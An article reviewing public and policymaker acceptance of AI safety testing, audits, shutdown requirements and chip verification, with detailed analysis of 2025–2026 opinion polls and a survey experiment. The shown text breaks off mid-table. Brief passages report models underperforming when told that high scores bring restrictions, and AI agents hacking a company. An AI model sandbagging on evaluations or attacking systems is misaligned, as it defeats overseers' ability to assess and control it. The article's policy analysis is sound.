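# Public and policymaker acceptance of AI safety testing, audits and verification

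## The safety checks, the people asked to accept them, and what acceptance means

Safety checks on artificial intelligence (AI) are technical procedures that developers, auditors and governments use to show others that an AI system, or the company behind it, meets a safety rule. They range from a test report on a company's website to foreign inspectors visiting a data centre. Governments and researchers propose them mainly for frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable AI systems. These checks need the consent of other people, most of whom (voters, legislators, company directors, diplomats) cannot judge them technically. Understanding why these people back a check, believe its result, write it into law or refuse it takes opinion research and political history as much as computer science.

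General-purpose AI models can do tasks as different as drafting a letter and explaining laboratory methods. The safety checks are a response to the worry that such a model may do harm that nobody foresaw or that a user intended. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, lists help with biological and chemical weapons among the main risks. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because, after testing, they could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help with such weapons.

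### One claim and six ways to check it

A claim that an AI model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon covers every user, every way of asking and every stage of the work. At least one developer has claimed less. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) presents four kinds of evidence about the model Beam: what it knows, what it can do when it works through a task by itself, whether it refuses dangerous requests, and how much it improves the performance of people who use it (called "uplift"). The developer concludes that Beam's contribution is "immaterial relative to the open-weight baseline". Open-weight models are those whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. If those models already give some help, the developer's conclusion could be true even though Beam can also help someone build a weapon.

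The simplest thing the company can do is publish. Disclosure is a duty to publish or report safety plans, test results or incidents, though much of what companies release today is voluntary. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated a plan in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, gives results on biological knowledge and the design of experiments, using both public tests and tests that Meta keeps private. It warns that the tests do not cover every ability that could matter in real use. A journalist or a court can later compare a document like this with events, but readers cannot use it to confirm what the company says. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside examination of AI companies, points out that public information rarely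 gives the exact conditions of a test, or enough detail to tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Companies also have a good reason to withhold details of biological weapons tests, because a full account could help someone make such a weapon.

In an audit, someone other than the developer examines the developer's systems, practices and safety claims against a standard. The auditor works from material that outsiders never see, such as the model's internals, records of how the company reached its decisions, and interviews with staff. In the example, the auditor could confirm that the company ran its published tests on the version it sells. The auditor could also judge whether the tests were good, and whether a thief could copy the model and remove the safeguards that make it refuse requests. How much an audit establishes depends on how deeply the auditor may investigate,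 which Brundage and colleagues grade in four levels. They also warn that a correct conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

Pre-release testing is narrower, because testers look mostly at the model and less at the company. They check the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour before the company makes it available. All developers do some of this themselves, so the argument is over testing by governments. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order provides for voluntary early access of up to 30 days, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). A House bill would make such reviews compulsory and extend them to biological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that private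 testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Government testers could ask questions that draw on secret knowledge of weapons. They could also red-team the model, which means attacking it as an adversary would, for example by rephrasing a request until the model stops refusing.

If the testers get a workable recipe out of the model, the company's claim is false, but a month of failed attempts does not prove it true. Bengio and colleagues make the general point that finding no risks in tests does not mean the risks are low. They describe an "evaluation gap", in which results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. One reason in biology, according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), is that accuracy on written or simulated tasks may not predict performance at the laboratory bench.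 A model with a high score may be of little use to a novice in the lab, while one with a modest score may help in some way that nobody thought to test. Models may also behave differently when tested. Some can now distinguish tests from ordinary use, and in some experiments models scored lower after researchers told them that high scores would bring restrictions.

Now suppose the testers did miss something, and three months after release a biologist shows that the model gives real help. A shutdown requirement, often called an "off switch" or "kill switch", is a rule that a developer must be able to switch off or withdraw a model. It limits the damage if the company's claim is false, but it provides no evidence that the claim is true. A regulator could at least rehearse a shutdown by ordering the company to cut off access and timing the response. The company can withdraw a model that runs only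 on servers it controls, but not one whose weights it has released, because nobody can recall copies that others have already downloaded. Withdrawal also can't take back instructions that a user has saved, and it happens only after someone has noticed the harm.

Developers train and run their models on large numbers of specialised processors, and a chip check is a function in or around such a chip that reports or limits where or how it operates. In one design, trusted servers at known places send the chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is near. This design relies on a secret cryptographic key inside the chip, and Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's position. Other designs would cap the flow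 of data between groups of chips, so that nobody could easily join many of them into one large training run. For the company in the example, a location check could back the supporting claim that the chips running the model are in the data centre where the safeguards operate and have not gone to an undeclared buyer, but it could not show whether a user's question concerned yeast or anthrax.

The remaining check, verification, matters when governments doubt each other. It lets one party check whether another is keeping a rule or agreement without taking its word. For example, two rival states might promise each other to block any model that can help build a biological weapon, when the company operates in one of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how such agreements could be enforced, divides them into the rules, an institution that enforces the rules and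 settles disputes, and the technical mechanisms. Inspectors might count the chips in a data centre, install cameras and rerun part of the operator's declared work. Before testing the model, they would need to know that it is the one in use. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure computing environment for this, in which only code that both sides have approved can run and neither side sees the other's secrets, but they doubt that existing chips would be secure against a well-resourced state.

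The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors combine accounts of nuclear material with site visits, cameras and satellite images. Visits to data centres are possible now, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), but they take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring. They also reach only the sites that inspectors know about. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that reviewing the training done on monitored chips cannot rule out work in a secret data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think the search for hidden sites will be the first part of any such regime to fail as dangerous models come to need less computing power. Satellites reliably find facilities above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 high-end chips, but may miss smaller ones.

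### Four meanings of acceptance

Saying that people "accept" one of these checks can mean at least four things. The first is stated support, the share of people who say in a survey that they favour a measure. A woman states support when she tells a pollster that the government should test the company's model. She gives up nothing by saying so, and her answer doesn't measure the issue's salience, meaning how much it counts for her against other issues when she votes.

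Trusting the checker is different from supporting testing. A person trusts the checker if she believes the testers when they announce that a model passed. Someone who expects companies to lie may favour testing for that reason, but still disbelieve the government that does it. People are best served by calibrated trust, which rises and falls with the checker's reliability, so more trust is not better when the checker is bad.

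Adoption means that a measure enters law, a binding rule or a signed agreement. Compliance means that those it covers do what it requires. Here, the company would have to hand over the real model on time, not a tamer version. Either can happen without the other. According to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, a November story by the Associated Press, President Trump asked leading AI companies in September 2026 to police themselves as part of a voluntary safety pact, but his administration has not said how it will monitor what they do. Signing such a pact counts as adoption, but without monitoring, outsiders have little way to tell whether a company complies. Companies can also go along with a check that no law requires, as when they voluntarily give testers early access.

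Stated support, trust, adoption and compliance each require different evidence. A pollster can measure stated support in a week, and an experimenter can measure trust by showing people different checkers and comparing their answers. Adoption is on the public record. Compliance is the hardest to establish because only someone with access to the company can do it, and the parties are negotiating that access.

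### Who has to agree, and what they risk

The public has the least say over any particular check but is affected by the result. Its main risk is false reassurance. People who treat a clean test result as conclusive may stop pressing for better checks, and they bear the harm if the result was wrong. A slow or clumsy check would also hold back the useful work AI models already do in healthcare and research.

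Decision-makers, meaning the legislators and officials who can turn a proposal into a rule, face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave society exposed. Either choice also carries political risk. A minister who clears the company's model is responsible for that decision if someone later makes a weapon with its help, while one who holds the model back for months and finds nothing will have to explain what the delay achieved.

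The third group consists of the companies and states that must open themselves to inspection. An audit can expose a company's trade secrets, delay its product while rivals sell theirs, and create a written record of its faults. Brundage and colleagues argue that the company also stands to gain, because an audit can catch problems before they become costly incidents, win over hesitant customers and provide evidence in court that the company took care. To protect secrets, they propose letting only part of the audit team read sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a non-disclosure agreement, and publishing a shortened report. But if only the careful companies take part, they pay for audits while the public remains exposed to the careless ones.

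The stakes are higher for a state, because inspectors who come to count chips may learn what else the chips are doing, and because the state may keep the agreement while the other party cheats. Less intrusive methods are mostly still proposals. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes on-site inspection as established but invasive, and location checks by response time as novel but not invasive. Scher and Thiergart observe that physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. A state that wants a verifiable agreement soon must therefore accept more intrusion than one willing to wait years for research, which is a large part of why acceptance by states is a political problem even where the engineering problems can be solved.

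### Judging the checker

A legislator deciding whether to rely on the news that the company's model passed its tests would need to know some biology and a good deal about how AI tests go wrong to assess the tests directly. Even with that knowledge, she could not see the questions if the testers kept them secret to avoid teaching someone how to make a weapon, and the full audit report might go only to the company's board and a regulator. The testing procedure may also be unpublished. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the White House had not released the voluntary testing framework it finalised in August. The company might also change the model before she finished reviewing the information she could get.

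AP compares AI safety testing to car crash testing, which is easier for laypeople to understand. US government researchers put dummies in cars, run the cars into walls and publish the data. Few viewers understand the engineering, but everyone knows what happens when a car hits a wall. They have no similar knowledge to help them interpret a score on a set of biology questions.

A legislator can find out who pays the people who did the checking, who can dismiss them, whether the company chose what they saw, and whether they publish bad news as well as good. AP's account of CAISSI, the Commerce Department division that tests AI for the American government, consists largely of such facts. The division has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, and two former officials told AP that its staff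 had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that politics will influence its findings, while others think that being closer to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Private evaluators have a different weakness, because companies can limit their access or stop using them.

Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", a non-profit body with government-approved standards and the power to revoke bad auditors' accreditation. This would spare the legislator from assessing every firm, though she would have to decide whether to trust the new body. Her evidence about the model would also be indirect. Because a checker with no conflict of interest can run a poor test and a compromised one can report a true result, she will sometimes be wrong about the model even when she is right about the people who tested it.

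## Opinion polls on testing, audits and shutdown requirements

Most Americans polled about safety checks on AI say they want them, nearly always by more than two to one. It is less clear which checks they want, because pollsters have asked about everything from published test results to undefined "guardrails." The polls also measure only stated support.

Verasight's self-funded *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) found that 89% of adults supported making AI companies publish the results of safety tests on their most powerful systems. The same share supported review of those systems by independent evaluators before deployment, and 81% would let the federal government block the release of a risky one. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) reports a survey from a week earlier, also in June, in which 86% of likely voters agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch.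 The institute is an American group that does research and polling on advanced AI.

Other pollsters asked broader questions. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup survey conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy organisation. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) covers a Fox News poll that a Democratic and a Republican firm ran together. *Artificial Intelligence* (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026) reports two rounds of a University of Pennsylvania survey, about four months apart. Quinnipiac University polled in late September 2026, after a run of security breaches by AI systems. Bloomberg's account of the results appears in Claims Journal as *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). In October, the University of Georgia polled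 voters in that state by telephone for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026).

| Pollster and sponsor | Sample | Date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup with the Special Competitive Studies Project (Vigers and Lall) | US adults, nationally representative | 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% keep rules, 9% speed, 11% unsure |
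| Beacon Research and Shaw & Company for Fox News (Balara) | 1,002 registered voters, drawn at random from a voter file | 15–18 May 2026 | Should regulation put protecting the public interest or promoting innovation first? | 80% public interest, 19% innovation |
| AI Policy Institute, own survey | 1,007 likely voters from opt-in web panels | 10–11 June 2026 | Agree or disagree: the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch" | 86% agree, 6% disagree, 9% unsure |
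| Verasight, own survey | 1,690 adults from a panel with mixed recruitment | 18–19 June 2026 | Support or oppose requiring (a) public disclosure of safety-test results, (b) independent review before deployment | (a) 89% support, 11% oppose; (b) 89% support, 12% oppose |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, own survey | 1,320 adults from a probability-based panel | 16 June–19 July 2026 | Has the government done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI? | 68% too little, 22% about right, 8% too much |
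| Quinnipiac University (Claims Journal) | 1,202 adults | 24–27 September 2026 | How important are guardrails? Should safety come before innovation? | 91% very or somewhat important; 81% safety first |
| University of Georgia for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution | 1,000 likely voters in Georgia, by telephone | 7–15 October 2026 | Should the government do more to regulate AI, or should companies regulate themselves? | Nearly 70% government |

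Most of these questions measure the general direction of opinion. Vigers and Lall point out that Gallup did not ask which rules Americans want to keep. A person can also call guardrails important while picturing anything from a content filter to a licence. Another Quinnipiac question came closer to asking about audits, and a vast majority favoured making companies meet independent safety benchmarks even if that slowed development.

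The off-switch result is the least specific of the figures for a named check. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the survey, that it told people nothing about cost and described no mechanism. The report lists several things researchers mean by an off-switch: controlling access to specialised chips, cutting off or restricting a deployed model, and shutting down a data centre's power or network. Voters who agree with the statement may picture someone unplugging a machine, and their agreement does not show whether they would accept an order that took offline a product they use.

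### Eight wordings and two bans

The AI Policy Institute also asked about federal oversight of advanced AI in eight different ways. Five questions made people choose between two approaches. The other three described a single proposal, gave arguments for and against it, and asked for support or opposition. Each allowed "not sure", which between 12% and 18% chose. The published toplines give these shares for the side that favoured more oversight:

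| Oversight option | Other side | All | Democrats | Republicans | Independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory guardrails on advanced models | No regulation, 8% | 78% | 82% | 77% | 74% |
| A bill making companies run safety tests before release | Oppose, 13% | 71% | 72% | 72% | 69% |
| Focus on safety review | Focus on AI opportunity, 19% | 69% | 74% | 62% | 70% |
| Formal review, compared to that for new drugs | Light-touch oversight, 20% | 68% | 76% | 64% | 63% |
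| Required government review | Voluntary review, 22% | 65% | 70% | 62% | 62% |
| A formal review process that White House officials were considering | Oppose, 19% | 65% | 64% | 66% | 65% |
| Government-led safety standards | Company-led standards, 24% | 62% | 67% | 61% | 57% |
| Testing by government experts for national-security risks | Oppose, 23% | 59% | 56% | 65% | 56% |

The question that produced the 78% result was worded most favorably to regulation. Under the losing option, users would bear all responsibility for illegal acts and companies would face no new rules, while the winning option was described as stopping AI from helping to make bioweapons or escaping human control. The choice between required and voluntary review is much closer to the one American officials face, since the executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary early access. Voters still preferred required review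 by 65% to 22%, although support was only 50% among those aged 18 to 34.

Oddly, the mildest of the eight proposals had the least support. The federal government already tests some models by agreement with the companies, and 59% supported that, while 71% supported a bill to make tests compulsory. Companies would run the tests under the bill, whereas government experts run them under the voluntary agreements, so some people may support testing more than they support government testers. But the questions also differ in the risks and objections they mention. Because the same people answered all eight, we can't tell from the results which difference in wording affected their answers. To find out, a pollster would have to vary each feature at random, as researchers do in conjoint experiments.

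One organisation got answers 19 points apart from reasonably two-sided questions on roughly the same subject. An advocate could accurately quote the 78% and an opponent the 59%, but the table shows no majority against oversight among Democrats, Republicans or independents.

The institute's report has a section headed "Partisan differences are negligible", which gives 11 points, on export controls, as the widest gap in the study. But the institute's own toplines show 12-point gaps between Democrats and Republicans on both drug-style review and the choice between safety and opportunity. A chart heading in the report also claims that more than 65% of Republicans support every oversight measure tested, but their support for four of the eight items above is between 61% and 64%.

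These gaps are imprecise. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Crosstabs* (2026) divides the sample into 362 Democrats, 339 Republicans and 305 independents. If the full sample's margin of 4.2 points widens as usual for smaller groups, it is about 7 points for each party, and a gap between the parties must reach about 10 points before chance is an unlikely explanation. Republicans' nine-point lead over Democrats on testing by government experts is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. It would be unsurprising, though, if Democrats were less supportive of testers who work for Donald Trump, since 94% of them disapproved of his performance in the same survey.

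Two questions about data centres are more revealing than any of the eight. When the institute asked people to choose between allowing data centres in their community with no AI-specific rules and banning new ones, 57% chose the ban. When the alternative was data centres whose AI systems would be subject to guardrails, support for the ban fell to 38%, and 47% chose the guardrails. Support for the ban fell by almost the same amount in each group: from 63% to 44% among Democrats, 49% to 29% among Republicans and 59% to 41% among independents.

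These answers can be consistent. A voter who likes regulated data centres best, no data centres second and unregulated ones least would choose a ban over no regulation in the first question, then regulation over a ban in the second. The pattern is even stronger for AI itself. A temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's beat no regulation by 63% to 17% but lost to guardrails by 66% to 21%. A campaigner could use this one survey to claim that nearly two-thirds of voters want to halt more powerful AI, or that only a fifth do.

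The guardrails in the data-centre question went beyond safety to include protections such as retraining for workers, and some of the 47% may have been responding to those. Even so, the pair of questions gives readers reason to be careful with the many polls that ask only whether people would accept a data centre nearby, because some of the opposition may be to unregulated AI rather than to the building.

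The options a poll offers can also change which side a party's voters take. Fox News asked voters to choose between coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and acting independently. They split 51% to 49%, with six in ten Republicans for independence. The AI Policy Institute asked about shared safety standards, gave arguments on both sides, and found 55% in favour and 26% against, with Republicans in favour by 49% to 33%. Gallup asked about developing AI technology with a broad coalition of "allies and friendly countries", with a smaller group of close allies, or alone, and only 19% of Republicans chose alone. The first two questions were about rules and the third was about technology, and together they don't give a negotiator a consistent answer on whether Republicans would back a verified agreement.

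### Whom people want to do the checking

Gallup asked who should test AI systems before release, and 72% of respondents chose independent experts, 48% the government and 37% each company. The shares add up to more than 100%, so respondents could evidently choose more than one answer. When asked who should write the rules, 54% chose the government, 53% chose companies working together on a shared set, and only 16% chose each company writing its own.

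The institute found 62% support for government-led standards, but its question offered only the government and the companies. When Gallup included independent experts as an option, less than half of adults picked the government as a tester. Verasight's 89% support for review by independent evaluators is consistent with a preference for independent experts. But "independent experts" is an attractive label that names no organisation, and respondents did not have to consider who would pay the experts or what happens if a company denies them access, both problems for real auditors. When the AI Policy Institute described the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that tests models, and asked about establishing it in law, 64% were in favour and 17% opposed. Among political independents, 29% were unsure.

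Many Americans support government oversight of AI, but trust in the government to regulate it is low. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compilation of data on AI, cites a 2025 Ipsos survey in which 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. That was the lowest share in any country surveyed, compared with 54% globally and 81% in Singapore. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 44% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI effectively and 47% did not. The 13-point gap between the two surveys may come from their wording or samples, but both figures are well below the 62% who want the government to lead on standards. People can prefer government oversight despite distrusting the government if they distrust AI companies more.

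In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Verasight asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their industry. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the proposals mainly served the companies, rising to 53% among adults under 30. Another 15% thought public interest and self-interest counted equally, 9% thought the proposals mainly protected the public, and 33% were unsure. The wording may have slightly raised the share who chose the companies' own interest, since that answer included an explanation about favouring established firms and blocking competition.

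People can distrust the tech industry's motives and still want it to have a role in regulating AI. In the Fox News poll, 54% of voters gave the tech industry a great deal of responsibility for addressing AI regulation, compared with 51% for the federal government. Julie Durham, a Georgia Republican who uses ChatGPT daily, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution "it's got to be dual", meaning that both should be accountable.

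During a public dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic over a particular model, Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to determine whether the model was safe. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) highlights that Americans trust the government twice as much, by 30% to 14%, but doesn't mention that 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion. Republicans, whose president was on one side of the dispute, chose the government by 38% to 9%. On a more general question about such disputes, 49% would give the government the final say and 15% the companies, with 35% unsure.

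### How far to discount the majorities

One reason these figures may overstate support is agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out. The off-switch item is vulnerable to it because people could only agree, disagree or say they were unsure, and they heard no objection. Two other statements about control that the institute presented in the same form drew 82% and 84% agreement. Support was no higher than 78% on any of its eight oversight questions, which all presented an alternative or an objection.

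*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults that allows a rough estimate of how much people's tendency to agree with survey statements affects the results. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), the statement "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" averaged 4.90, and the opposite statement, beginning "I oppose", averaged 3.40. Without this bias the two averages should add up to 8, because someone who answers 6 to one statement ought to answer 2 to the other. They add up to 8.30, which suggests that the tendency to agree raised each average by about 0.15. Correcting for this small effect leaves average support at 4.75, still mildly above the neutral point of 4.

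The lack of a "don't know" option is a bigger problem for Verasight's 89%. Its regulation items offered only four answers, from strongly support to strongly oppose. When the same survey let people opt out of questions on the industry's motives and on who should judge safety, between 33% and 56% did. Some of the 89% must therefore be people with no view who found it easier to choose support. If 35% of the sample would have opted out, and all of them had been counted as supporters, support would fall to 54%. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports similar shares choosing "strongly support", 55% for disclosure and 53% for independent review, which could serve as more cautious figures.

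The AI Policy Institute bought its sample from opt-in web panels, whose members volunteer for surveys and may differ from other people in ways that weighting does not correct. Verasight recruits partly at random, by post and text message, and partly through online advertising. Polls with better samples found support in the same direction, which weakens the sampling objection. Fox News drew names at random from a voter file and did most of its interviews by telephone, Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, and both found large majorities for putting the public first or for more regulation. Neither asked about an off switch or audits, so their polls do not confirm the 86% support for the former or the 89% for the latter.

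Sponsors influence poll results mainly through the wording of the questions. The AI Policy Institute describes itself as independent, but its report *The AI Safety Majority* plainly argues for a position. An Ipsos and Google survey in 21 countries, summarised by Stanford HAI, asked people to choose between advancing science and medicine through AI innovation and protecting industries that AI may affect through regulation. Innovation won by 58% to 41%. In the Fox News poll, which set innovation against protecting the public, innovation lost by 80% to 19%. The two polls differ in the populations they surveyed as well as in the choices they offered.

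Even naming a proposal's sponsor can change support for it. Verasight described a proposal to move half of AI companies' stock into a publicly owned fund. It told a random half of its sample that the proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders, a left-wing independent, and the other half only that it came from "a Senator". Support was 64% with the name and 69% without it. Among Republicans, it was 48% with the name and 59% without. The Republican groups were small and the stock plan is not a safety check, but both halves read otherwise identical text, so this is a cleaner test than comparing two polls. Support for safety checks may be just as sensitive to a prominent politician's backing.

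The most serious objection to these polls is that people make up their opinions when the pollster asks. This is more likely with unfamiliar subjects, and the share who say they are unsure does seem to depend on how easy the pollster makes it to say so. In a 2025 survey across all fifty states, which Stanford HAI also reports, 41% thought federal regulation of AI would not go far enough, 27% feared it would go too far, and more than a third were not sure. Annenberg asked a similar question with "about the right amount" as a middle answer, and only 1% were unsure. In its spring round, however, 33% of the same panel could not say whether federal or state government should take the lead. People seem to know whether they want more or less regulation but to be much less sure which institutions should be responsible, and most proposals for audits and testing differ on that point.

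Annenberg's survey gives some direct evidence of how stable opinions are, because 1,241 people answered in both rounds. A correlation of 1 between people's first and second answers would mean perfect consistency, and 0 would mean that the first answer did not help predict the second. The correlation was 0.64 for the expected impact of AI on the country and 0.55 for the question about a local data centre. These opinions were about as stable as people's reports of how often they use AI (0.66) and how much they had heard about it (0.56). The centre published no such figure for its regulation question, and no survey seems to have asked the same people twice about audits or an off switch.

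Voters' answers to the paired questions in the AI Policy Institute's survey were also consistent. As a group, they preferred guardrails to a ban and a ban to no regulation, and they preferred guardrails to no regulation when those two were paired directly. This consistency would be unlikely if people were inventing answers, unless they were all choosing whichever option sounded moderate. Daron Shaw, whose firm helps to run the Fox News poll, is more cautious. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat* (2026), he calls attitudes to AI regulation "fluid".

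Democrats and Republicans agree more closely on specific measures than on whether the government has done enough. Agreement between the parties is often the best evidence that people are not just following their party's cues. Verasight found that 90% of Democrats and 88% of Republicans supported disclosure. In Annenberg's summer round, 80% of Democrats but only 58% of Republicans thought the government had done too little. The Georgia poll was taken days after the president and the leading companies had agreed that the industry would police itself, so its question about regulation came close to asking for a verdict on the president's policy. Even so, 61% of Republicans preferred more government regulation, compared with 82% of Democrats, a gap similar to Annenberg's.

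### What goes with support

Age, sex and income do little to predict who wants regulation. Bullock and colleagues used the 2023 survey to model support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced AI, adding predictors in three stages. Demographics, political orientation and exposure to AI accounted for 6% to 8% of the variation between people. Adding trust in government, companies and AI raised this to between 20% and 28%. Adding perceived risk, measured by questions about harm to oneself, the country, future generations and human survival, raised it to 46%.

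Other things being equal, people who scored one standard deviation higher on perceived risk scored about half a standard deviation higher on support for slowing AI, and slightly more than that on support for bans. People who trusted AI more were less supportive of both, and those who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI, but these associations were much weaker.

Bullock and colleagues conclude that people with more trust in government are more supportive of regulation. Their measure combines a plain question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. On its own, the plain question correlates negatively with support for slowing AI (−0.28) and for bans (−0.20). People who trust governments also tend to trust companies and AI, and people who are trusting in general see less need for regulation. The combined measure shows a positive link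 only after the model holds the other kinds of trust constant. The result therefore does not show that public demand for government checks would rise if people trusted government more.

*Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025), a German study, analysed a June 2023 telephone survey of 1,506 people using a Bayesian network, a map of which answers help to predict which others. Support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on whether people thought the European Union's planned rules were adequate and on which parties they meant to vote for. The first link may be less informative than it sounds, since "the rules are not strict enough" and "there should be legal requirements" are nearly the same opinion. The researchers also decided in advance that some links could run in only one direction, so the map cannot show that changing one view would change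 the other.

Both studies describe 2023, and neither included questions about audits or testing. Their findings imply that if support follows perceived risk, it should be higher now, after a year of alarming incidents.

### The incidents of 2026, and how much AI counts

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, and other breaches came to light over the following weeks. The available polls show no jump in general support for safety rules. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% favoured keeping rules for AI even if development slowed. In May 2026, Fox News found that 80% put the public interest ahead of innovation, and in late September Quinnipiac found that 81% put safety ahead of innovation. The questions were worded differently, so this comparison could miss a modest shift, and with four-fifths already in favour, support had little room to rise.

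Annenberg asked identical questions in both rounds, which allows a better comparison, but the period is less useful because the second round ended on 19 July, the day before OpenAI discovered that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. The share saying that the government had done too little went from 65% in February and March to 68% in June and July, a change within the margin of error. Opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose more, from 49% to 61%. Quinnipiac found the same trend over a longer period, with opposition to a local data centre rising from 65% in March to 72% in September.

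Local concerns such as electricity bills seem to shift people's views more than danger in general. A poll of 3,008 registered voters by the magazine The Argument, in late May and early June, is an extreme example. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while 6% named AI as one of their two top issues. Since 25% of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two, few of those who expected extinction gave the issue priority.

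The title is harsher than the evidence warrants. A voter may expect a catastrophe and still rank rent higher because she doesn't know what a politician could do about the catastrophe. In the Fox News poll two weeks earlier, which asked about AI alone, 77% thought it extremely or very urgent for the government to address AI regulation. The Fox question measures concern about AI, while Jain's measures its salience relative to other issues, which will matter more to a legislator deciding how to spend a session.

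The importance voters give an issue can change quickly. Jain compares AI to abortion, where polls before the Supreme Court overturned Roe v. Wade in 2022 did not show how badly the decision would hurt Republicans once it took effect. He thinks danger stays theoretical until people see it in their own lives. By the end of September, Bloomberg's report on the Quinnipiac poll described AI as a key issue in the midterm elections, with candidates of both parties running against its expansion. The report attributed this to the effect of data centres on local communities and the fear of losing jobs. A candidate could campaign on both concerns without promising to have AI models tested.

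## Survey experiments and public consultations on regulatory choices

A conjoint experiment can show which features of a proposal voters care about, which the AI Policy Institute's eight oversight questions did not. Another weakness of polls is that people answer before they have thought about the subject, so a public consultation survey first gives them a briefing and arguments from both sides.

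### How a conjoint experiment weighs one feature

Suppose researchers want to know how much people care who tests an AI model. Their proposals also differ in what happens when a model fails: either the company pays a fine or the government blocks the release. That gives four possible proposals. A computer picks two at random, each person chooses the one she prefers, and after a few thousand choices the researchers count how often each proposal won. With invented figures, the result might look like this:

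| | Company pays a fine | Government blocks release | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company tests its own model | 35% | 45% | 40% |
| Outside auditor tests the model | 55% | 65% | 60% |
| Average | 45% | 55% | |

The experiment paired company testing and outside auditing equally often with a fine and with a blocked release, which separates the effect of who does the testing from the effect of the penalty. Proposals with an outside auditor won 20 percentage points more often than those with company testing, and blocking the release instead of imposing a fine added 10 points. A poll that compared only company testing plus a fine with outside auditing plus a blocked release would show a 30-point difference without separating the two effects.

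The 20-point gap is relative to the alternative offered, and it would probably be larger if the alternative were no testing at all. It also does not measure how many people prefer auditors, because a minority who always choose the auditor can produce the same gap as a majority who lean slightly that way.

### The seven-country experiment

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used this method with 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They ran the survey through online panels in December 2025.

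The proposals varied in three ways: whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation in AI, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally. Respondents compared nine pairs of proposals, three each on AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. Before each set of three, they read a short passage on the benefits and risks of AI in that area. They also rated every proposal from 1 (strongly oppose) to 7 (strongly support).

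Proposals meant to improve safety won 56% of the time and those meant to promote innovation 44%, a gap of about 12 points. Respondents also preferred rules written by government to rules written by companies, and international rules to national ones, but only by about 3 points each, roughly a quarter of the gap between safety and innovation.

The 12-point gap understates how often people picked safety when they had to choose. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so when both were about safety, one had to lose. Excluding those pairs, the published figures imply that the safety proposal won about 61% of the time, and about 65% among Americans. Both figures are well below the 80% of American voters who put the public interest ahead of innovation in the Fox News poll. Carelessness may explain some of the difference. Respondents picked the first proposal 56% of the time,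 and 39% failed an attention check that told them to tick only "radio" and "TikTok" in a list of news sources. Those who passed leaned slightly further towards safety.

Results varied widely by country. The table gives the win rate of proposals with the first-named feature minus that of proposals with the second, in percentage points. A minus sign means the second won more often, and an asterisk marks a gap small enough to be due to chance.

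| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over companies | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
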